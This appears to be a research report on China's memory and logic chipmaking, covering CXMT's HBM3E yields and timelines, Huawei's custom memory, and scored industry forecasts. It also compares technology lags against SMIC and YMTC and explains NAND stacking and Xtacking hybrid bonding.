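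That seems to have happened. On 31 August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Two Chinese AI chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing it and could use it in products in 2027.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises less favourable details that two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters in late October. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, at a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If both figures cover the whole process, CXMT needs 27 to 40 printed dies for each working eight-high stack, and SK Hynix needs about 11. One of the sources said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and that it would probably cost more than comparable foreign chips.

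CXMT's yield on HBM3E was therefore about the same as Wang and colleagues' June estimate for its HBM3, which is easier to make. That could mean CXMT is improving or, given the test results, that the chip labeled HBM3E is nearly the same as HBM3.

The two months end on 28 December 2026. On 25 November, Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported that limited production was under way, but it names no source and repeats the October yields, so it adds little.

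### Huawei's own memory, and YMTC's part

TimesLIVE's *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* (2024), a Reuters story, reported that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI processors, aimed to produce HBM2 by 2026 with Chinese partners, including the sanctioned DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (January 2026) described Jinhua as making HBM2E on mature processes, with improving yields but on a limited scale.

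In September 2025 Huawei announced two types of its own memory for its Ascend 950 processors. HiBL 1.0, the cheaper type, is for recommendation systems and the early stage of answering a query. HiZQ 2.0, for training and generating answers, has a capacity of 144 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. That is about the bandwidth of three or four HBM3E stacks, each of which can reach 1.2 terabytes per second.

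Downing reported in November 2026 that Huawei was shipping this memory without naming its maker. CXMT is one candidate. It has sent samples to Huawei, and Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to produce custom HBM together. Jinhua is another candidate, though it seems too small to supply the memory for a flagship processor alone.

A new Huawei design has added to the uncertainty. 王's *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a custom HBM at an engineering conference in February 2027. The design bonds five layers together as whole wafers, includes a memory controller and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. It is unclear whether the design is related to HiBL or HiZQ. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes the doubling as a doubling of density over the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now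 mass-produce.

The extra connections compensate for slower chips. Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each. Standard HBM4 has 2,048 connections at 8 gigabits per second or more, which gives about 2 terabytes per second. With 4,096 connections, Huawei could match that at 4 gigabits per second each, a speed much easier for the DRAM circuits to reach.

When whole wafers are bonded, however, the maker cannot pick out the good dies first, so a bad die in one layer can spoil the good dies above and below it. If each of the five layers had a yield of 80%, only 33% of the stacks would work, even with perfect bonding. At CXMT's modelled HBM die yield of 35%, about 0.5% would work. Huawei would need smaller dies, very good yields or a design that can work around faulty sections.

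YMTC has the most experience in China bonding wafers in volume, because every Xtacking chip requires it. In the 2024 Reuters story, YMTC said it could not mass-produce HBM. Around that time, its affiliate Wuhan Xinxin began a project to package HBM using hybrid bonding and YMTC's technology, with equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. Shilov's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* reported that Wuhan Xinxin had begun ramping up HBM2 in March 2024, but in January 2026 Tom's Hardware described Wuhan Xinxin as still developing its through-silicon vias. Its progress also depends partly on CXMT or a similar supplier, because it would need another company's DRAM dies. YMTC would be a logical partner for Huawei's five-layer design, but no report names it as one.

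### Foreign HBM still reaching Chinese buyers

Chinese AI chips have mostly relied on Korean memory. Ray Wang reports in *Mapping China's HBM Advances* that Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four HBM2E stacks and the 910C uses eight, and that these stacks came mainly from Samsung before the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Wang and colleagues believed in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting foreign HBM3, partly through intermediaries in other countries.

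In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarised a report in The Information that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship processor, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei reportedly asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix said they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The report gave no volumes, but Huawei's request is good evidence that Chinese HBM supply falls well short of demand, because a company with enough memory of its own would have little reason to make it.

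Prices also suggest a shortage. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Ordinary DRAM became much more expensive too, so not all of the rise reflects scarcity in China. Popa reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose.

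A rough calculation shows how far CXMT could relieve the shortage. A wafer that holds about 1,050 ordinary 16-gigabit DDR5 chips would hold about 260 to 350 HBM dies if each HBM die is three or four times as large. At an overall yield of 25%, that is enough for 8 to 11 stacks of eight dies. The 5,000 wafers a month that CXMT devoted to HBM at the end of 2025 would make 40,000 to 55,000 stacks a month, enough for about 5,000 to 7,000 processors like the Ascend 910C. The 30,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect by the end of 2026 would supply 30,000 to 40,000 processors a month, or 360,000 to 480,000 a year. For comparison, Ray Wang estimated that Nvidia was on course to ship about 1.4 million of its H20 processors in 2025, before the US effectively banned their sale to China.

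### Why ordinary DRAM comes first

CXMT could use more wafers for HBM, but it would probably lose money. Wang and colleagues estimated in June that ordinary DRAM gave CXMT much higher margins than its HBM and more than three times as many bits per wafer. HBM would therefore have to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and packaging would add to its costs. If the threefold figure reflects only die size, lower HBM yields would make the ratio higher. With yields of 80% for ordinary DRAM and 25% for HBM, it would be nearly ten.

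The price of smuggled HBM makes it less clear that ordinary DRAM is the better use of CXMT's wafers. An HBM3E stack holds 24 or 36 gigabytes, so $4,000 a unit is about $110 to $170 a gigabyte. Ordinary DRAM sold for very roughly $20 a gigabyte in the third quarter of 2026, based on a world market of about $200 billion and moderate growth in output since 2024. At the broker's price, HBM is worth five to eight times as much per gigabyte. That would bring in more per wafer than ordinary DRAM if making HBM cut CXMT's bits per wafer by two-thirds, but not if it cut them by nine-tenths. CXMT might not get that price for a slower chip, but HBM could soon become the better use of a wafer if the shortage lasts and yields improve.

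CXMT may also make HBM for political reasons. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will raise its HBM capacity to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. That would increase its share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12%. CXMT's prospectus mentions no HBM project, and the planned spending goes to ordinary production lines and general DRAM research. This is weak evidence about its plans, because a company worried about the Entity List has good reason not to advertise work on AI memory.

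### How the HBM forecasts scored

In spring 2025, Ray Wang forecast dates for particular generations of HBM and estimated that CXMT was three to four years behind. In December 2024, when CXMT's most advanced HBM was HBM2, he had estimated six to eight years. The new estimate relied on CXMT's plans, especially for HBM3 in the first half of 2026, a date CXMT missed. In July 2026, the share-trading site Webull quoted SemiAnalysis' Wang as saying that CXMT was "roughly four years behind" on HBM. By these estimates, the gap did not shrink between spring 2025 and July 2026.

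Press timetables for CXMT's HBM3E differed by about a year. In June 2025, Liang and Li's *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap* reported a 2027 target. Three months later, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of mass production in 2026, which would cut the gap to two years. The most optimistic claim came in June 2026, when Wccftech's *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years* repeated a Seoul Economic Daily report that Chinese firms had matched Samsung and SK Hynix on HBM3.

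| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, sources of the South China Morning Post: CXMT may need up to four years to sell HBM | Small-scale HBM output after about two years | Right as an upper limit, too slow as an estimate |
| January 2024, SemiAnalysis, quoted by Ray Wang: HBM3E could ship by mid-2025 | Customers were testing samples in autumn 2026 | Too fast by at least a year |
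| 2024, Nikkei, cited by TrendForce: HBM mass production in one to two years | About 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Roughly right on timing, at very small scale |
| Spring 2025, Ray Wang: HBM3 mass production in the first half of 2026 | Still in testing that spring | Too fast |
| June 2025, Liang and Li: HBM3E launch in 2027 | Limited production planned for late 2026 | About right |
| September 2025, Chen: HBM3E mass production in 2026 | Limited production planned for late 2026 | Close on date, wrong on scale |
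| October 2025, DIGITIMES: HBM3 mass production in 2026, HBM3E development complete in 2027 | HBM3 stalled; HBM3E reached risk production in August 2026 | Too fast on HBM3, too slow on HBM3E |
| Late 2025, Zakaria: HBM3 yield unlikely to pass 40% before the second half of 2026 | Estimated at about 25% in June 2026 | Right |
| January 2026, TrendForce: limited immediate effect on the world market | No Chinese maker had HBM in volume | Right |
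| Spring 2026, Mujtaba: HBM3 mass production unlikely in 2026 | No report of it | Right so far |
| Mid-2026, Morningstar: CXMT sells HBM3 commercially by 2026 | No report of it | Probably wrong |
| June 2026, Wccftech: capacity of 300,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 | About 30,000 expected | Too high by about ten times |

The Wccftech figure is close to CXMT's total DRAM capacity, so somebody probably mistook one for the other.

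Most of the mistaken HBM forecasts since 2024 were too optimistic, unlike those for ordinary DRAM, which erred in both directions. Forecasters who predicted a start date often took it from the company's plans, while those who looked at yield or materials orders were more accurate.

### A repeat of DDR5, or the limit of catch-up

The argument for quick catch-up relies on how fast CXMT has moved from one generation to the next. Ray Wang originally estimated that it was six to eight years behind with HBM2. The leaders have supplied HBM3E since 2024, so if CXMT started in late 2026, the gap would shrink to two or three years. CXMT has also recovered from yield problems before. DIGITIMES reported that it had heat problems with DDR5 in early 2025, reworked the masks it uses to print the chips, and had yields above 80% by autumn, according to Chinese reports. It also has large profits to spend and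 Chinese customers with few alternatives.

Much of that gain depends on the product being called HBM3E. If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, it should be compared with the leaders' first HBM3. Ray Wang estimated that HBM3 in 2026 would put CXMT about four years behind, which implies that the leaders started in 2022. The gap by performance would therefore still be more than four years.

Zakaria argued that CXMT would stall at about HBM4 or HBM4E, with the base die as one of the main reasons. Up to HBM3E, memory makers could build the base die on a DRAM process. SK Hynix and Samsung now use logic processes for it, which help them reach more than 10 gigabits per second on each connection. Micron kept a DRAM process for HBM4 and lagged behind them on speed. CXMT could copy Micron, which would reduce bandwidth by an estimated 10%, or use an older 12 nm logic process. For HBM4E it would need advanced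 logic chips, which China struggles to make and Taiwan's TSMC might refuse to supply. It would also need finer DRAM than Zakaria thinks it can make at a reasonable yield without EUV machines.

These limits have not caused CXMT's problems so far. HBM3 and HBM3E don't need a logic base die, and Zakaria judged that CXMT's 1z process was good enough for HBM3. CXMT's problems are yield and stacking experience, which other memory makers have improved with practice. CXMT will probably make HBM3E in useful quantities in 2027 or 2028, by which time the leaders will be selling HBM4E, and stay about as far behind as it is now. A custom design such as Huawei's could change that, because it would get its bandwidth from more connections and would not have to match the leaders' speeds. If T-Head or Cambricon sells a processor with CXMT's HBM3E in 2027, that would support the optimistic reading, especially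 if a teardown finds bandwidth close to SK Hynix's. If Huawei is still asking its customers to find Korean memory at the end of that year, that would support the pessimistic reading.

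## Whether memory closed its gap faster than logic

A common claim holds that China has caught up faster in memory than in logic, the chips that compute. Testing it requires a definition of catching up. Technology lag is the time between the leader's first shipment of a product and the follower's first shipment of its equivalent:

lag = Chinese maker's date − leader's date

A firm that has always been three years behind is not catching up, even if that lag is modest. To catch up, it has to shrink the lag from one product to the next, so each kind of chip needs at least two measurements. By this test, NAND caught up much faster than logic. Ordinary DRAM did only a little better than logic, and its clearest advantage is in sales.

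### SMIC's record in logic

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Like TSMC in Taiwan, it manufactures chips that other companies design, and it has made Huawei's processors since Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020. Process names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" no longer match any dimension on a logic chip, so teardown firms compare processes by transistor density.

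SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown by Ahmad and Wagner (2026), reports that N+1's successor, N+2, reached the market in late 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats the view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's 7 nm process, N7.

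The next step took about two years. In June 2025 there were rumours that Huawei's new laptop processor used a Chinese 5 nm process, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the chip was still made on N+2. That December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a denser process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, though it was "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

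Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 of N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process. Most of the gain over N+2 came from shrinking the standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic circuits. Its footprint depends on the cell height and the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates:

- N+2: 252 nm × 63 nm = 15,876 square nanometres;
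- N+3: 228 nm × 57 nm = 12,996 square nanometres;
- a possible N+4: 198 nm × 54 nm = 10,692 square nanometres.

N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2. Ahmad and Wagner project that a hypothetical N+4 would add a similar amount and reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about level with TSMC's 5 nm process, N5. If SMIC needed another two years for that step, N+4 would arrive in late 2027, seven years after N5. They expect it to take longer, because each shrink is harder than the one before.

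SMIC does not publish yields for these processes. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 good enough for phone chips but expected low yields on the much larger dies in data-centre processors. The Kirin 9030 is about 140 square millimetres. If defects fall at random and 80% of dies that size work, about 33% of dies five times as large would work (0.8⁵). If 60% of the smaller dies work, about 8% of the larger ones would.

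In September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two dies to raise density (TechNode, 2026). IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the 9030 Pro. Huawei's counting method gives higher numbers than Ahmad and Wagner's. Huawei also divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one, so each layer averages 119 million per square millimetre, about 23% less than the 9030 Pro. The two dies use about 241 square millimetres of silicon.

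One online analyst judged from die photographs that the logic die uses N+3 and the other die uses the older N+2. Downing (2026) reported in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits. The chip is an advance in packaging and shows no sign of a new SMIC node.

### The lags compared

TSMC began volume production of its 7 nm process in 2018 and of N6 around the end of 2020. N5 also dates to 2020, since Huawei was among the first customers for it before Huawei's supply ended late that year.

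| Kind of chip | Product or process | Leader's date | Chinese maker's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | First 3D NAND | 2013 | YMTC, 2018 | About 5 years |
| NAND | 232 layers | Micron, July 2022 | YMTC, by November 2022 | 4 months at most |
| NAND | Over 300 layers | SK Hynix, due in first half of 2025 | None by August 2026 | Over 1 year and growing, if SK Hynix was on time |
| DRAM, by product | LPDDR5 | Samsung, July 2019 | CXMT, November 2023 | 4.3 years |
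| DRAM, by product | 16-gigabit DDR5 | 2021 | CXMT, late 2024 | 3 to 4 years |
| DRAM, by node | 1z | 2019 | CXMT, late 2024 | 5 to 6 years |
| DRAM, by node | 1a | Micron, January 2021 | CXMT, September 2026 | 5.7 years |
| HBM | HBM2 | Estimate of the lag only | CXMT, 2024 | 6 to 8 years |
| HBM | HBM3E | 2024 | CXMT, limited production due in late 2026 | 2 to 3 years |
| Logic | 7 nm class | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, by 2022 | About 4 years |
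| Logic | N6 class | TSMC, about end of 2020 | SMIC, late 2025 | About 5 years |
| Logic | 5 nm class | TSMC, 2020 | None by December 2026 | Over 6 years and growing |

YMTC closed nearly all of a five-year gap between 2018 and 2022, and then some of the gap reopened.

CXMT is still five to six years behind by node, although it met its own timetable. In early 2025, Li reported in *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* that CXMT planned to mass-produce its fifth generation of DRAM in late 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT announced mass production on 20 September, along with two 24-gigabit LPDDR5X chips.

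HBM shows the largest improvement on paper, but that improvement is the least reliable because CXMT's HBM3E may match only the leaders' HBM3. Benzinga's *China Is Coming For SanDisk* (2026) quoted Counterpoint's Hwang as expecting Chinese firms to make HBM3 in the first half of 2027, about five years after the leaders.

SMIC's lag grew. If N+2 counts as its first proper 7 nm process, the early lag was about five years rather than four. In that case, SMIC held its position through N+3 and has lost ground only because it has not yet reached 5 nm.

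### One DDR5 chip, several lags

The choice of dates can change the answer a great deal. CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip has at least four defensible lags:

- **About three years**, the TechInsights figure, runs from the leaders' mass production in 2021 to the chip's appearance in retail modules. SemiWiki dates the first of these modules to late 2024.
- **About four years** separates first sale from first sale. Korean firms first commercialised DDR5 in 2020, according to Jo (2026), in *Korea’s memory fortress under pressure as China advances*.
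- **Four years or a little more** separates volume from volume. CXMT announced mass production in November 2025, though its accounts suggest moderate sales earlier that year.
- **Five to six years** separates the nodes, if CXMT's process matches 1z.

Li's dates would give a fifth answer, that CXMT is eight years behind, because the article labels the leaders' 16 nm DRAM as 1y and dates it to 2016. That date probably belongs to an earlier node. Ahmad and Wagner, who compare bit density instead of nanometre labels, also match CXMT's process to 1z.

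The three-year figure is the best known but the least consistent, because it compares the start of the leaders' volume production with CXMT's first sale. The 4.3-year figure for LPDDR5 has the same flaw. Li reported that CXMT launched LPDDR5 in late 2024, which would make that lag more than five years. If the same milestone is used for every company, CXMT probably gained on the leaders between the two products, by perhaps a year.

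This also explains much of the disagreement among Korean experts. Jo reported an estimate that the DRAM gap was two to three years. Shim Dae-yong, a former SK Hynix executive, put it at more than five years and thought it might be widening, according to TrendForce's *HBM Expert Says Korea–China Memory Gap Exceeds 5 Years* (2026). Shim was talking about process technology, and the node dates support his five-year figure. They don't yet show the gap widening, though Shim expects 1b, the node after 1a, to be the harder test.

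Logic also has a product lag. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs like Android flagships from three years earlier. The bank and research firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, put the gap between Huawei's phone chips and Apple's at about three years for the Kirin 9050 Pro, down from about four for the previous generation. So DRAM and logic are both three or four years behind by product, and five years or more behind by process. Comparing DRAM's three years with logic's five or six mixes product lag with process lag.

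Bernstein's estimate is the best evidence that logic has been catching up, but it covers only one generation and depends on what counts as equivalent. The efficiency gap is much wider. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core and drew 1 watt rather than 4.5, so it did 5.4 times as much work per watt. Huawei says the 9050 Pro's fast cores use 41% less power at equal performance, which would close part of that gap.

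### Density, cost and market share

In early 2025 YMTC's newest NAND was about as dense as SK Hynix's and Micron's. SMIC's N+3 has about 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's N5, and 38% fewer than the densest version of Intel's 18A process. DRAM is harder to compare, because CXMT's estimated shortfall in bits per wafer reflects yield as well as density.

There is no cost figure for SMIC comparable to Wang and colleagues' estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit. Ahmad and Wagner say that N+3 cannot match N6 on cost because SMIC needs more patterning steps to reach the same density. N6 is a five-year-old process that TSMC sells for budget phones, so SMIC's cost disadvantage against TSMC's current processes is presumably larger.

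Memory's lead over logic is widest in market share. YMTC's share of the NAND market has more than doubled since late 2022. In the second quarter of 2025, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still held 93.4% of the DRAM market, according to Caixin Global (2025). A year later CXMT alone had 10% of DRAM revenue, mostly because of higher prices. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reported that CXMT's capacity nearly tripled, from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025 is 265,000.

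Nothing similar has happened in advanced logic. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese contract manufacturer, at the government's direction. This may ease the shortage somewhat.

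But comparing all memory with only the most advanced logic overstates memory's relative progress. A phone maker can use DRAM from an older node if it meets the standard. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some units of a Huawei phone and Samsung memory in others of the same model. An older logic process usually makes a processor slower or hotter, which buyers notice.

A fairer comparison would include the older logic processes, where Chinese firms have done well. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reported that China's contract manufacturers ran their plants at full capacity, raised prices and made money in the first half of 2026, mostly by serving Chinese customers. Hsiao still saw a gap at the leading edge.

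### Which version of the claim survives

Chinese memory also started further behind than logic. Morningstar estimated that CXMT had once been six to nine years behind, while SMIC was about four years behind at 7 nm. A firm nine years behind has more years to close, and it can close some of them by skipping generations, as CXMT did. IC Insights estimated that Chinese-owned firms made about $6.5 billion of chips in 2018, of which $5.5 billion came from contract manufacturers such as SMIC. Chinese-owned memory production had barely begun, so its later growth looks especially fast.

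Layer counts don't measure density, and the gap they show depends on which YMTC chip is compared. Jo compared Chinese 232-layer NAND with Korean chips of 286 to 321 layers, which would give YMTC 28% fewer layers than the tallest Korean chip. YMTC's newer chip probably has 267 active layers, which would reduce the gap to 17%.

Logic also beat some forecasts. According to heise online, when N+2 appeared in 2023 it was unclear how far SMIC could refine it without newer lithography machines. N+3 then matched the density of TSMC's N6. The 5 nm rumours of 2025, however, overestimated SMIC's progress. The surprise at N+3 reflects how low expectations were, and SMIC's lag behind TSMC did not shrink.

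The claim that memory closed its gap faster than logic is strongest for NAND, where YMTC closed almost the whole gap in four years while SMIC closed none of its process gap. Only a weaker version holds for ordinary DRAM. CXMT gained market share much faster than China's advanced logic makers seem to have, and it stayed five to six years behind on process while SMIC fell a further year or two behind. For HBM, the dates are too recent and the products not comparable enough to support the claim.

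### IC Insights' prediction that logic would be harder

In June 2019 IC Insights forecast that Chinese firms would need decades to become competitive outside memory, which it called "an even more difficult problem" than memory. For advanced chips, its ranking of memory as the easier problem has held up in NAND and, by market share, in DRAM. The DRAM dates support it less, and HBM does not support it.

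However, the forecast was mostly about other products, such as analog chips and microcontrollers. Chinese manufacturers make many such chips on older processes, and their full plants in 2026 suggest that this part of the forecast was too pessimistic. But Hsiao attributes the full plants mainly to domestic demand, and they don't prove that Chinese designs can win customers abroad. GigaDevice, which CXMT's founder started in 2005, became well known for its microcontroller designs but has no factories of its own.

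"Decades" means 2039 at the earliest, so it is too early to score the timing. The ranking of which problem was harder deserves partial credit, and was more accurate than IC Insights' estimate of how hard memory would be.

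## Whether memory's lighter need for fine lithography explains the difference

YMTC nearly caught up with the leading NAND makers between 2018 and 2022, while SMIC stayed four or five years behind TSMC. Neither company could buy an EUV lithography machine. A popular explanation is that memory needs fine lithography less than logic does, so lacking EUV hurt memory makers less. This fits NAND well but DRAM less well, because a modern DRAM chip has finer lines than most processors, although those lines repeat in a way that older DUV machines can handle.

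The finest lines that a machine can print in one exposure depend on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for repeating lines. The limits are therefore:

- for the best DUV machines, 0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 36 nm, or a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 72 nm;
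- for the EUV machines now in general use, 0.25 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = 10 nm, or a pitch of 20 nm.

In practice, chipmakers use a single exposure down to a pitch of about 76 nm with DUV and about 30 nm with EUV. For finer pitches they use multiple patterning, which combines several exposures or adds deposition and etching steps that divide the pitch.

### How NAND adds bits without finer printing

NAND makers once raced to print smaller cells, as DRAM makers still do. According to 腾讯科技's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年*, flat NAND stopped shrinking at 16 to 19 nm, when makers could no longer control charge leakage and interference between neighbouring cells. Building upwards changed which machines mattered. A 3D NAND maker works in roughly this order:

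1. It deposits alternating films of oxide and nitride, one pair for each layer of cells.
2. It etches deep, narrow holes down through the whole stack.
3. It lines each hole with a film that traps charge and then with a thin layer of silicon that carries current. Each point where a hole crosses a layer becomes a cell.
4. It cuts long slits in the stack, dissolves the nitride and fills the gaps with tungsten, which forms the word lines.
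5. It etches the edge of the stack into a staircase, so that every word line has an exposed ledge, and lands a metal contact on each ledge.

One printed pattern of holes defines the cells in every layer below it, so a maker can add layers without printing anything smaller. Choe's measurements show how completely YMTC relied on this:

| YMTC chip | Gate layers | Hole depth (µm) | Bit-line pitch (nm) | Cell footprint (µm²) | Density (gigabits per mm²) |
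|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 39 | 2.74 | 39 | 0.018 | 0.84 |
| 64 layers | 73 | 4.14 | 39 | 0.021 | 4.42 |
| 128 layers | 141 | 8.49 | 39 | 0.021 | 8.48 |
| 232 layers | 253 | 12.0 | 39 | 0.021 | 15.03 |

Between YMTC's 64-layer and 232-layer chips, the number of gate layers rose 3.5-fold and density rose 3.4-fold, while the cell's footprint and the bit-line pitch did not change. The pitch is 39 nm, half of 78 nm, so a DUV machine can reach it with a single round of pitch-halving, which YMTC already needed for its first chip.

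In 3D NAND, the difficulty shifted from fine lithography to etching deep holes. As a hole gets deeper, fewer of the etching ions reach the bottom and the sides tend to bow or twist. Yole Group's *YMTC 232-layer 3D NAND memory* calculated that a single hole through the 232-layer stack would be 109 times as deep as it was wide. YMTC avoided this by building the stack in two decks, of 128 and 125 word lines. The holes in each deck are only about 55 times as deep as they are wide, roughly the same as in a 128-layer chip etched in one go, but YMTC has to print and etch the holes twice and line up the upper set with the lower. It also thinned each layer, cutting the vertical spacing of the word lines by about 20%, so the finished stack was only 11.9 micrometres tall.

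### Xtacking and hybrid bonding

A NAND chip also needs control circuits to read, write and address the cells. In a conventional 3D design, these circuits sit beside the cells and take up 20 to 30% of the chip, according to IT之家's *消息称三星、SK海力士已获得长江存储Xtacking架构部分技术使用权* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix later saved that space by building the cells on top of the circuits, on the same wafer. But the high temperatures needed to make the cells can damage transistors already on the wafer, so the circuits underneath have to be sturdier and slower.

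YMTC builds the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then joins them. Each wafer has a flat, polished insulator surface with small copper pads set into it. YMTC treats the surfaces with plasma, aligns the wafers face to face and presses them together so that the insulators stick. Heating then joins each copper pad to the one opposite, without solder. This is called hybrid bonding because the insulator and the metal both bond in the same joint. The cells end up upside down above their control circuits.

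Yole measured a pad spacing of 0.8 micrometres, which allows about 1.6 million connections per square millimetre. This spacing is twenty times that of the bit lines, so bonding needs precise alignment but not fine lithography. The wafers were misaligned by only 22 nm, which left about 6% of the pad surface mismatched.

According to IT之家, which draws on public material about Xtacking, using separate wafers makes the chip about 25% smaller than the conventional layout, shortens the production cycle by 20% because the two wafers are processed at the same time, and cuts three months from development. These figures probably come from YMTC, but the area saving is believable because the control circuits used to occupy about that share of the chip. Rivals who already put the circuits under the cells would save much less area, so the separate wafers would appeal to them mainly for better transistors.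 Claire Wen, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Nikkei Asia that a memory maker could even have a contract manufacturer make the logic wafer, according to 财闻's *三星电子和SK海力士采用长江存储芯片堆叠技术* (2026).

Yole found that YMTC's density rose 3.5-fold over two generations, from the 64-layer chip to the 232-layer one. Almost all of that gain came from extra layers, since the 64-layer chip already used Xtacking. 권 described YMTC as using Xtacking to add layers with its existing machines despite the American controls. Xtacking's bonding keeps the control circuits out of the way but doesn't make deep holes easier to etch, so YMTC still needs good etching machines.

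### Whether Samsung licensed YMTC's patents

The Korean press has reported since early 2025 that Samsung is paying for YMTC's bonding patents. If so, that would be good evidence that YMTC did more than avoid a lithography problem. TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Patent from China’s YMTC* (2025), citing ZDNet, reported that Samsung would use a YMTC patent starting with its tenth-generation NAND, V10, which has 420 to 430 layers. Above 400 layers, the weight of the stack strains the circuits underneath, and moving them to a separate wafer removes the problem. Mobile World Live repeated a Chosun Daily account that described the deal as a cross-licence, which lets each company use some of the other's patents.

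TrendForce's *Samsung Expedites Adoption of Hybrid Bonding through YMTC’s Patent Authorization* (March 2025) said that Samsung would introduce hybrid bonding in its ninth generation, at 286 layers. That was probably wrong, because TechInsights' *NAND Technology Roadmap* (2026) places it no earlier than V10.

Nikkei Asia revived the story on 25 November 2026, citing three unnamed people who said that Samsung and SK Hynix had both agreed to use parts of Xtacking under cross-licences. 财闻 reports that YMTC did not respond, SK Hynix declined to comment, and Samsung would not discuss licensing but said that bonding had many advantages. TechPowerUp's *Samsung and SK hynix to License YMTC's Xtacking Technology* instead describes the Nikkei article as saying that the Korean firms were still looking to license the technology.

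凤凰网's *日媒：为量产400层闪存，三星海力士排队向长江存储要授权* (2026) notes that Samsung has never confirmed the 2025 deal either, and reports that Samsung began mass production of V10, which uses bonded wafers, in August 2026. Samsung's use of the method makes a licence plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows its terms or who pays whom.

The patent counts make a licensing deal more plausible. According to 凤凰网, the patent analysts KnowMade found 119 published hybrid-bonding patents from YMTC between 2017 and January 2024, against 83 from Samsung and 11 from SK Hynix. KnowMade's *YMTC’s Hybrid Bonding Patents* ranks YMTC among the leaders with TSMC and the American firm Adeia. However, a licence would not prove that YMTC's version was better, because a company may take one just to avoid being sued.

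YMTC was the first to use hybrid bonding in mass-produced NAND, but it did not invent the technique. 3D InCites' *Xperi Licenses Hybrid Bonding Technology to YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies Co)* reports that YMTC licensed the bonding patents of Xperi, an American company, after TechInsights had found hybrid bonding in YMTC's 128-layer chips.

Beijing may now have a say in any patent licensing deal with Samsung or SK hynix. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft rule that would require a licence to export 3D NAND bonding technology, but not finished chips or drives.

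### DRAM without EUV

DRAM makers don't have NAND's tall stack, so they still have to print smaller cells. Micron's 1α cell (1a in this report's other comparisons) covers 1,672 square nanometres, about a twelfth of the footprint of YMTC's NAND cell. But a DRAM array is one small pattern repeated billions of times, which lets a maker divide the pitch without extra exposures.

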